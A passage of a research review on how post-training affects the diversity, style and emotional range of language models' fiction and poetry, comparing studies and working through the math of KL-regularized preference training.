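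Variance in style appears to fall the most, from six times the human level in the base model to half of it after tuning. The sixfold figure reflects the spread of the base model's styles more than the quality of its writing. The base model wrote in so many styles that its output as a whole overlapped with human writing, which gave it the smallest distance from human style of any version (an MMD² of 0.25, compared with 0.52 after RLVR). The tuned models wrote in a narrower range of styles that was further from the human authors'.

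A comparison with human endings also sets one model against many writers, who together would be expected to vary more than any single writer. Li and colleagues therefore compared the five endings that each version wrote for the same opening. The variance among these endings fell to 0.83 of the base model's after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR. Most of the narrowing here came from DPO. Prompts and length can't explain the drop from SFT to DPO, since both models received the same prompts and wrote endings of similar length.

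RLVR changed little on any of these measures, so it is unlikely to be the cause in Olmo's case. The results support the broad claim about post-training, but because Ettinger and colleagues mixed safety examples into both the SFT and the DPO data, they are equally compatible with safety training having a large or a negligible effect.

### How much the prompt contributes

The step from the base model to SFT is the hardest to interpret because the prompt changed too. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received it in a chat format, with instructions to keep the same style and voice and to finish in about a given number of words.

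Li and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions alone by giving them to the base model as plain text before the story. On the *New Yorker* stories in this test, the base model's style variance fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 without any training. The SFT model scored 0.52 and the DPO model 0.34. Most of the apparent collapse in style can therefore come from the instructions. The later training stages did reduce the variance further, but starting from 0.70 rather than 3.02.

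Two other choices increased the base model's measured variance. Style averages from very short texts are noisy, and when the researchers based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance was 2.5 times the human level instead of six. They also generated all the endings at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often than it would using its original probabilities. This probably affects a base model more than a tuned one, since its probabilities are more spread out to start with, as Mohammadi found for Llama 2. In the other two collections, the base model's style varied slightly less than the human authors' did.

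The theme and emotion results hold up better. Adding the instructions made the base model's themes more uneven, raising the score from 0.093 to 0.100, whereas post-training made them more even. The instructions also reduced the share of the base model's sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity from 79 to 69 percent, still far above the SFT model's 37 percent.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a similarly large prompt effect in a tuned model. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue texts under a brief instruction and again under the long system prompt OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under the brief instruction. Some of what users take for a model's own style may therefore come from a system prompt they don't see.

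### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues reject the view that post-training acts like a good editor, cutting melodrama and settling the voice. They argue that the tuned model overshoots, ending up more muted than human writing and farther from it in emotion than the base model was. They also point out that the tuned model departs most from stories in *The New Yorker*, which are professionally edited.

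Their figures for the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity allow a check on the first reason:

| Percent of sentences | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Workshop stories | 26.5 | 44.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| StoryStar | 23.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 17.3 |

The RLVR model ends up below the human level in every collection, but closer to it than the base model is. On *The New Yorker*, it is 20 points below the human level, while the base model is 38 points above. The share of neutral sentences is the only measure on which the RLVR model ends up farther from the human level than the base model, by about a point. The SFT model is the closest to the human authors in all three collections. SFT seems to correct the base model fairly well, and DPO then seems to overcorrect.

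The argument from *The New Yorker* is stronger. Its stories have far more conflict and surprise than the amateur ones, so professional standards evidently do not require a muted tone. But the argument isn't decisive, because the magazine's editors also chose the stories, and the figures can't show whether their edits made the stories more or less intense.

The clearest sign of lost range is that the endings for the three collections became more alike. In the table, the human endings for *The New Yorker* and StoryStar differ by about 18 percentage points, and the RLVR model's by about 3. The greatest difference in style between any two collections, measured by MMD², fell from 0.61 for the human endings to 0.01. The tuned models were told to match the tone and voice of each story, so they failed to follow the prompt.

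The tuned model settled on a style close to common amateur fiction, so the stylistic loss was uneven. Between the base model and RLVR, its distance from human style more than doubled on *The New Yorker* but shrank from 0.088 to 0.018 on the workshop stories. Someone writing a conventional short story might find that post-training had improved the model's style.

### Does the pattern hold for other models?

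Li and colleagues repeated the test with base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but did not test the intermediate training stages. Unevenness of theme fell in all nine combinations of model and collection, though by only 0.001 in two of Gemma's three. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity also fell in all nine.

None of the three tuned models repeated the overshoot. On *The New Yorker*, all three came within about two points of the human endings to the same stories. Qwen fell from 67.6 to 38.9 percent, against 41.0 percent in the human endings. On the other two collections, all three stayed above the human level, and Llama hardly changed. Post-training made these models calmer than their base versions but not calmer than people. The muted tone that Li and colleagues describe in Olmo may come from that model's particular training recipe.

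Tuning had an even less consistent effect on style. The three base models already varied less than the *New Yorker* authors, at 0.39 to 0.47 of the human level. Tuning cut Gemma's figure to 0.09, lowered Qwen's somewhat and left Llama's about the same. On the amateur collections, Llama's style became more varied after tuning. Post-training can therefore greatly reduce a model's stylistic range, as it did with Gemma, but it doesn't do so consistently.

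None of these comparisons involved readers. Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the stories, and they call a reader study the most important next step. It is hard to know whether readers would notice or mind a change in thematic unevenness from 0.104 to 0.081. Li and colleagues also tested only continuations of human-written openings. An opening supplies the characters, the setting and much of the tone, so a model that has to invent all of these could show a larger loss.

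### Poems that readers found original

West and Potts (2025) did ask people, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They were following up on a complaint by the editors of *I Am Code*, a book of AI poetry, that poems had become worse as models became more aligned. They had three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The three were the base model, Meta's tuned version, and Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

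For each topic, the researchers took five poems from each model and showed them in pairs to online participants. Some participants chose the more original poem, others the more pleasant one, and others the one they preferred. The researchers turned the 720 choices into rankings with a version of the Bradley-Terry model and recorded which poem came first in each contest.

| Contests won, out of 4 | Original | Pleasant | Preferred |
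|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The coffee poems show the choice people were given. The base model's most original poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends by telling the poet's brain to wake up. The two tuned models wrote more generic poems. Tulu's has a rich aroma filling the air and calls coffee "a soothing friend", and Meta's also mentions an aroma and the morning.

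Across the poems, the rank correlation between originality and preference was −0.08, which West and Potts call slightly negative but is close to zero. People seem to have given originality little weight. Pleasantness correlated more strongly with preference, at 0.34. One of the base model's poems ranked first on preference, but their median rank was 10.5 out of 15, so most of them did badly.

The study is small, with 20 poems per model and about eight comparisons per poem in each contest. If the three models had been equally likely to produce the most original poem, the base model would have won all four contests about once in 81 tries. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result rests on only four topics. West and Potts also kept generating until they had enough poems of the right length, so the contests did not penalize a model for failing to write a four-line poem. The contests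 reward a model's best poem, which suits art but reveals little about how much the five poems differed from one another. Some of the originality may also have been oddness, since participants had no separate way to mark a poem as confused.

In their other experiments, which measured variety more directly, the tuned models seemed to produce what people think randomness looks like. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with a mild preference for 7. The tuned models chose 7 far more often, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The SFT version of Tulu was the least affected of the tuned models. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models covered the range better but avoided repeats. Their lists most often had no repeats, while the base models' lists most often had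 three, as did lists of truly random numbers.

### Matching the style of a text

Range can also mean the ability to change style between genres, such as sermons and romances. Milička and colleagues tested this by giving 16 models the first 500 words of each text in a varied collection of contemporary British writing, then comparing each continuation with what the human author wrote next. They used a measure from the linguist Douglas Biber, who grouped 67 grammatical features into six dimensions based on which ones tend to occur together. For instance, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both count toward how narrative a text is.

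The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human continuations. On average, it differed from them about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first, which is about as close as a model could be expected to get. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did well, especially at leaving things for the context to make clear, while nearly every tuned model spelled them out. Most of the tuned models also shifted toward a more informational, less personal style. Tuning hardly changed how narrative the texts were.

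In one example, a memoirist reflects on having used the word "hope" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama's base model continues in the same plain, slightly rueful voice. In GPT-4.5's continuation, hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving", and the narrator soon has a husband with a virus and a persistent cough.

Tuning may affect fiction more than other kinds of writing. Milička and colleagues compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that simply continues text and one for chat. On the two dimensions they single out, the modes differed mostly in humor, mystery, romance and general fiction, and barely in journalism and academic writing. But the text-continuing mode was not a true base model, since it had also been through RLHF. The comparison shows that chat tuning or the chat format affects fiction more than journalism, but not how far either mode had already drifted from the original base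 model.

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to these results. That fits the idea that a model's usual style depends on which wording it gives high probability, and more randomness does little to change that. But the benchmark's main scores are averages, so a model could match human style on average while varying too little from text to text.

The base models' advantage also depended on the language. A base model can only keep a range it has learned from its training text, and in Czech neither Llama nor davinci-002 produced usable text. The best Czech result came from a tuned model, Claude 3 Opus, but it was about as far from human style as the worst results in English.

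### The habits of newer models

The complaint about blandness dates from models most people no longer use. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and found a different problem. These models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down. They turn nouns into verbs ("calendar it"), string nouns together, drop the optional "that", and give objects and ideas verbs that normally belong to people or animals, as when a conversation eats its own tail.

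To check that the topic didn't require these choices, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a construction became rarer after translation, the model had used it where a plainer alternative existed. Machine translation makes any text plainer, so the differences between models are more informative than the drop itself. Among the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the effects were smallest in the base model, larger in the instruction-tuned model and largest in the reasoning model. The reasoning model's results resembled those of the frontier models.

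Clark and colleagues studied chat, coding and persuasive essays rather than fiction. The base models wrote only the essays, where the effects were weaker, and the reasoning model ran under a different system prompt from the other models. Their results still complicate the idea that tuning makes prose plainer, because the frontier models' writing contained more word pairs that never occur in the reference texts than back-translated versions of it did. A measure based on rare phrases could therefore score such prose as more inventive, even when every piece repeats the same few mannerisms.

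These habits may have more than one source. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on tasks with checkable answers pushes models to pack in information. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) introduces a score for how much of a model's overuse of particular words comes from preference training. The habits can also weaken from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features, although the two models' margins of error overlapped in all but eight.

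## Does the loss remain when only good writing is counted?

Base models produce more bad writing than tuned models, and bad writing can be very diverse. Some of the variety lost in post-training could therefore be bad writing. Neither Li and colleagues' comparison of endings nor West and Potts's poetry contests rule this out.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make this objection most forcefully in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They measure effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs of acceptable quality, and find that post-training increases it.

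### Ten stories, scored four ways

Suppose a base model writes ten stories, and only three are usable, each with a different plot. A tuned model writes ten usable stories, but four share one plot, three share another, two share a third, and one has its own. The tuned model's ten stories make 45 pairs, of which 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 share a plot and 35 differ. The base model's three usable stories make only 3 pairs, all of which differ.

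| Score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different usable stories, out of all ten | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Different pairs, if one usable story is enough | 24/45 = 0.53 | 35/45 = 0.78 |
| Different pairs, if both stories must be usable | 3/45 = 0.07 | 35/45 = 0.78 |
| Different pairs among usable stories alone | 3/3 = 1.00 | 35/45 = 0.78 |

Shypula and colleagues use some version of all four. Their formula for computer programs follows the second row. It counts a working program and a broken one as different, which here gives the base model credit for 21 mixed pairs. An appendix, however, states the rule as in the third row.

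Every row uses the same stories, but the base model wins only in the last one. The tuned model is better for someone who will read every story it produces, but someone who can easily discard failures may prefer the base model, which would need about 33 attempts to produce ten usable stories. The last row is also the least reliable, because it rests on only three stories. Three stories picked at random from the tuned model's ten would all be different 42 percent of the time.

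### Quality-adjusted scores for real models

Shypula and colleagues started with programs because a computer can check them. They gave models 108 loosely specified tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs. Models with preference training scored higher on effective diversity than base models, by 1.29 standard deviations, and than SFT models, by 0.77. But among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, by 1.31 standard deviations. So the reversal in the worked example happens in practice, at least for code.

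For fiction, the researchers used 100 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the results. Its instructions for judging stories listed six criteria, including readability, relevance to the prompt, plot logic and originality. It also scored pairs of stories for shared themes and ideas. There was no pass mark. Each pair a and b received

score(a, b) = difference(a, b) × quality(a) × quality(b)

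where every term lies between 0 and 1. Two completely different stories with a quality of 0.5 each score 0.25, and so do two perfect stories that are three-quarters alike.

On this measure, post-trained models scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than their base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.8 higher than SFT models. When quality was left out, the same judge rated post-trained models' stories as 3.6 standard deviations more alike than base models' stories. Shypula and colleagues therefore confirm the narrowing, but argue that the gain in quality more than makes up for it.

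That depends on the model. The table gives scores out of 100 from the paper's natural-language experiments for Llama 3.1 and the Tulu 3 models built on it, all prompted without examples.

| | Quality | Difference | Quality-adjusted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| 70B SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| 70B DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| 70B reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
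| 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| 8B SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| 8B DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| 8B reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

SFT helps both models because it raises quality with little loss of variety. DPO raises quality again but cuts the difference between stories by about half. These two effects roughly cancel in the small model, but in the large one the final version scores below the base model. Adding examples to the prompt reverses that order, lowering the large base model's score to 10.1 and raising the final model's to 18.6.

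These figures seem inconsistent with the reported advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT. Across both model sizes and three kinds of prompt, the final Tulu 3 model scores higher than the SFT version in three of six cases and lower in the other three. The paper labels these figures as results for all its natural-language experiments, so its summary for stories may be based on somewhat different numbers. In a smaller test on ten creative-writing prompts, the advantage was about one standard deviation and could have been due to chance (p = 0.074).

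Meta's own tuned versions of Llama 3.1 do worse still, scoring below the base model on quality-adjusted diversity at both sizes and with all three prompts. When the prompt included examples, the 8B tuned model even got lower quality scores from the judge than the base model did, which suggests that those prompts suited it badly. But with no examples, the 70B tuned model scored higher than the base model on quality (69.4 to 56.1) and still scored lower on quality-adjusted diversity (11.3 to 18.0). The benefit that Shypula and colleagues describe comes from the Tulu recipes, and post-training does not reliably provide it.

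The quality scores also come from a language model. If that judge favours assistant-style prose, it would inflate the tuned models' results twice, because the formula multiplies two quality scores together. Tutone and colleagues found that one judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to interpret than a test of whether a program runs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the same judge to compare stories by tuned and base models, but treats the verdicts only as supplementary context.

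### New phrases are not the same as varied stories

A second result in favor of post-training comes from Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*. It isn't fully independent, since Padmakumar also worked on the study by Shypula and colleagues. The researchers define the novelty of a text as

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality is the share of the text's n-grams that never occur in the model's training data, and quality is a score from GPT-4o. Their harmonic mean, a kind of average, stays low if either one is low, so gibberish and well-chosen quotations both score low.

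Originality could be calculated only for models with public training data, and the comparison covered one base model, OLMo-7B, and the version tuned with SFT and DPO. Each model completed 250 very short stories and wrote 250 single lines of poetry from instructions. For stories, the share of new five-word sequences rose from 37 to 42 percent after tuning, and quality rose from 0.77 to 0.85. For poetry, the share of new sequences rose from 41 to 71 percent, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. The poetry task closely resembles the instructions used in post-training, which probably explains part of its much larger gains.

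Padmakumar and colleagues measured how much each text differs from the training data. They had each model answer each prompt only once, so their study can't show how much a model's texts differ from one another. A model that gave every user the same original story would get an excellent score. The paper that introduced the Creativity Index also contradicts their result, finding that RLHF lowered originality. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because that paper searched for matches in a large collection of web text instead of the model's own training data. Saakyan and colleagues also asked professional writers about individual expressions and found that new word sequences are weak evidence of creativity.

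### Whole plots, compared with people

If post-training only removes bad stories, tuned models' stories should vary about as much as good human ones. D K and Hatzel's study tests this. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and, for each, two human stories with at least 100 upvotes, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten tuned models also wrote two stories for each prompt. Because the human stories were all popular, bad writing is unlikely to explain their variety.

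The researchers repeatedly took one story as a reference and used their method of comparing summaries to determine which of two others had the closer plot. Self-similarity is how often a story by the reference's writer was closer than one by a different writer. It would be 50 percent if the writer made no difference. All the Reddit users count as one writer here.

Human self-similarity was 30.8 percent, while Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9 percent. Excluding the small OLMo checkpoints, most of the other models scored between 80 and 90 percent, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

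The human figure is below 50 percent because a model's story was usually closer to a Reddit story than another Reddit user's was. Annotators leaned the same way, choosing the model's story in 8 of 11 such cases. This would happen if models wrote something like the average story. If stories are points scattered around an average with variance σ², the squared distance between two stories averages 2σ², while the squared distance between a story and the average is σ² on average. A model that always wrote the average story would therefore resemble each person more than people resemble one another, even though it had no range. D K and Hatzel interpret their results for the largest models this way.

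The percentages depend on which writers are compared. Among GPT-5's most confident choices, human self-similarity was 6.8 percent against the largest models and 50 percent against the small OLMo models. The small models' stories were unlike the human ones, so they gained no advantage from being average.

Stories by different models also resemble each other, so the loss of variety doesn't appear only because two stories by one model are being compared with two stories by different people. When the reference story was by a model, and one human story and one model story were compared with it, the human story was chosen as more similar to it only 9.2 to 16.8 percent of the time, even though nine in ten of the competing model stories came from a different model than the reference. Asking another model for a story evidently adds much less variety than asking another person.

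The experiment cannot show that post-training caused the problem, because it included no base model. D K and Hatzel left out the base version of OLMo 3 7B, which wrote incoherent stories and kept missing the word limit. In one way this supports Shypula and colleagues, since a model that writes no usable stories has no effective diversity, however much its output varies. But a base model's failure rate can vary with its prompt and size. D K and Hatzel gave the models only a bare instruction to write a story, which a base model has not learned to follow, and 7 billion parameters is small. In Shypula and colleagues' tests, the quality score of Llama's base model rose from 32 at 8 billion parameters to 56 at 70 billion. A larger base model, or one given the opening of a story to continue, might well have been good enough to include.

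The remaining evidence about training comes from the OLMo checkpoints. The SFT version had the lowest self-similarity of any model, 62.6 percent, and self-similarity was higher in the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning. All three could write coherent stories, so the loss of incoherent ones can't explain the increase after SFT. The increase came at the same stage where Li and colleagues saw style narrow most.

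### How much of the likeness comes from the prompt

Stories written to the same prompt will have something in common whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which examines a well-known claim that language models have converged into an "Artificial Hivemind". The paper behind the claim compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the similarity it found comes from answering the same prompt, but they leave open whether the models have converged.

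This criticism largely doesn't apply to D K and Hatzel's experiment, because the people and the models answered the same prompts. When they repeated it with three stories from three different prompts, the models still resembled one another more than they resembled people, though less strongly. The human story now won up to 31.9 percent of the time.

A newer and much larger study leaves the question more open than its size might suggest. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, analyzed 51,240 stories that five models wrote for 10,248 prompts. The study describes each story by 213 features, such as its chronology and how its conflict ends, and calculates

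RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

D_same is the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, and D_matched is the distance when the second model had a similar but different prompt. D_same was smaller by a proportion of 0.409, so the stories were about 41 percent closer together when the models shared a prompt.

Two people would presumably also write more similar stories if they shared a prompt, and the study has no human figure for comparison. Sedaghat Payam left the human stories out because the prompts had been derived from them. Removing the features most closely related to each prompt hardly changed the result (0.406), but this removed only about two of the 213 features. Sedaghat Payam describes the index as a contrast with the chosen controls, not as a tendency of the models apart from their prompts.

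The stories come from *StoryScope* (2026), which does include human writers. Across 61,608 stories, it finds that human writers use a wider range of structures, while AI stories state their themes more openly, link cause and effect more neatly and follow chronological order more closely. The models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these studies of fiction tests a model released since mid-2026, so they can't show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

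### One reader or a million

Diversity across outputs hardly matters to a reader who wants one story. That reader needs the story to be good, and the chance of that favors the tuned model by ten to three in the worked example. A novelist who asks for ten ideas and will read them all needs a score that combines quality and variety. Shypula and colleagues' measure is the right one for this case because it gives no credit for bad ideas or repeats.

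The situation is different for a culture that reads millions of stories. Suppose the tuned model only ever writes its four plots, in the same proportions. A million requests would then produce 400,000 stories with its most common plot and none with a fifth. If three in ten of the base model's stories remained usable, a million attempts would yield 300,000 usable stories, more than anyone could read, so its low success rate would no longer limit variety. At this scale, the useful measures are the variety among good stories alone and the comparison with human writers, so D K and Hatzel's results are more directly relevant than those of Shypula and colleagues.

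But somebody has to find the 300,000 good stories among the 700,000 bad ones. Publishers and readers do this for human writing, but few chatbot users would do it for a base model. They may not have to if they select as they write with the model. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023) in which essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-tuned model were more alike than essays written with help from a base model.

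## Why would training on human preferences narrow a model's writing?

A request for a story has many good answers, so preference training could in principle teach a model to avoid the bad ones and keep writing all the rest. Whether it does depends on how it treats small differences in reward, and on which stories raters prefer when several are equally good.

### What the training objective favors

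RLHF, as in InstructGPT's training, weighs the average reward against β times a penalty for drift from a reference model, known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The probabilities must also add up to 1. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard tool for maximizing something under a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

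r(y) − β ( log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives the best policy, meaning the ideal set of probabilities for this objective:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the same formula in a different way, and DPO is based on it, so the argument applies to both main kinds of preference training. Real training only approximates this optimum.

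Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, because the exponential factor is the same for each. If the reference model writes ghost stories twice as often as heists and both earn the same reward, the trained model will also write them twice as often. But a small β magnifies the effect of unequal rewards. The strange story from earlier, which 35 of 100 readers prefer to a conventional one, has a reward 0.62 points lower. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes the conventional one 65 percent of the time, matching the readers. If β is 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten in the exponent, so the odds favour the conventional story by about 490 to 1 and the strange one almost vanishes from the output.

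Some researchers think the training objective itself causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards, the ideal policy is itself narrow, so a better training algorithm would not help. Under the formula for that policy, a good story that the reference model rarely wrote stays rare even when it earns the same reward as a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards.

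### Adding a taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after its method of prompting for more variety, put more of the blame on the raters. They propose that people rate familiar text more highly even when it is no better, and call this typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to think better of text that is easy to process. As a measure of familiarity, they use the log probability of a text under a base model. The reward then has two parts,

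r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy turns exp(α log π₀(y) / β) into π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y) / β )

Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so training simply raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Any positive α makes that power greater than 1, which favors answers that were already common. Suppose a model has three equally good plots for a prompt and α is twice β, so the power is 3:

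| | Plot A | Plot B | Plot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cubed | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Probability after | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Training reduces the effective number of plots from 2.8 to 1.9. The chance that someone who asks for ten stories gets none with plot C rises from about 11 percent to about 60 percent.

Nothing in this derivation involves safety. Raters who cared only about helpfulness would narrow a model in the same way if they had this bias.

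The reference model can be the SFT model instead of the base model, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues when they measured drift. In that case, training multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The bias then narrows the writing further only if broadly the same writing is typical of both models.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

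Zhang, Yu and colleagues found the bias in HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Each standard deviation of extra probability multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. They also ran five base models on four preference datasets, one with ratings by GPT-4. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than its rival in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

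These estimates of α can't go straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer and the regression used the average per token. For an answer of T tokens, a per-token α gives a power of 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.01 for a 500-token story. Even a power of 1.01 has some effect on long texts, because their total log probabilities differ so much. If one 500-token story is more predictable than another by 0.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), the bias multiplies its odds against the other by about ten. That is still far weaker than the effect of cubing the probabilities. The HelpSteer data therefore support a real tilt toward the familiar, but they aren't enough on their own to show a collapse.

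It is also unclear how much of raters' preference for typical text is bias. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer or more relevant, and clear writing is often easier to predict. Raters who chose that answer would be responding to its quality, but α would reflect their choice as a preference for typical text.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had difficulty producing pairs of stories that were equally good but not equally predictable. They used Zephyr, a tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, and so did picking out the less predictable of its ordinary stories, but both methods turned up stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a river is shown on a map and then, in the next line, is missing from it. The two researchers, reading blind, preferred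 the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. The sample is tiny, and they had picked half of the pairs for being extreme, but the result suggests that raters can have good reasons for choosing predictable text.

Much also depends on who the raters are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts from prompted AI models. The general readers favored the AI text for writing quality (an odds ratio of 1.82), while the trained readers favored the human text by almost eight to one. The general readers also barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). A reward model built on such ratings can learn little beyond what those readers' tastes have in common. These results don't prove that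 the general readers liked the AI text because it was familiar.

Developers also use preferences from language models, and the evidence for typicality bias is weaker there. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the base and tuned versions of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When the question was which story was better, post-training raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point in every judge, though the data do not rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. When the question was which story was more creative, one version of Zephyr chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87 percent of the time. These are small models, so larger judges may behave differently.

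### Fewer choices at each word

If training sharpens a model's probabilities, the effect should show up while it writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with what they call the branching factor,

B = exp( average entropy per token )

which is the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing among. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on several tasks, including story writing, and found that tuning divided the branching factor by between 2 and 5. At the start of a text it could fall from about 12 to 1.2.

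These reductions multiply from token to token. If the figures of 12 and 1.2 held for the first five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 249,000 equally likely openings (12⁵) and the tuned model about 2.5 (1.2⁵). With so few alternatives left, raising the temperature can add little variety.

Tuning causes only part of the predictability. The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, even in base models and even when the prompt is random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced what a model had written so far with random tokens, its branching factor jumped and then began to fall again. In tuned models, the branching factor starts lower and falls faster.

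Yang and colleagues think tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains, by teaching it to begin with stock words such as "Sure". To test this, they had a Llama 3 base model write answers and let a small tuned model supply a word whenever the base model's next word was uncertain. The branching factor dropped quickly, and the small model supplied most of its words near the beginning. This agrees with the sharpening formula, in which training makes the base model's most likely outputs even more likely. But the small model stepped in where the base model had the most options, so some of the drop may come from the design of the test. The test also used questions and instructions instead of stories.

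Their results by training stage are evidence against the idea that preferences alone cause the narrowing. On a story task, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3 percent and DPO lowered it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect (25.6 percent, against 14.9 percent for SFT). In a third set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training by either DPO or reinforcement learning lowered it only to 2.17. Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern in Zephyr's stories, which an outside model scored as 24.9 percent less surprising per token after SFT than before it, with no further drop from DPO. But Li and colleagues found that most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's style came with DPO. The importance of each stage evidently varies with the model and the measure used.

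### Professional writers are harder to predict

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared models with authors one sentence at a time. Each of 28 models read a *New Yorker* or workshop story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence. The same model then scored its own sentence and the author's for surprise per token. The table gives the median ratio of the author's score to the model's for some of the *New Yorker* results, so 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising per token.

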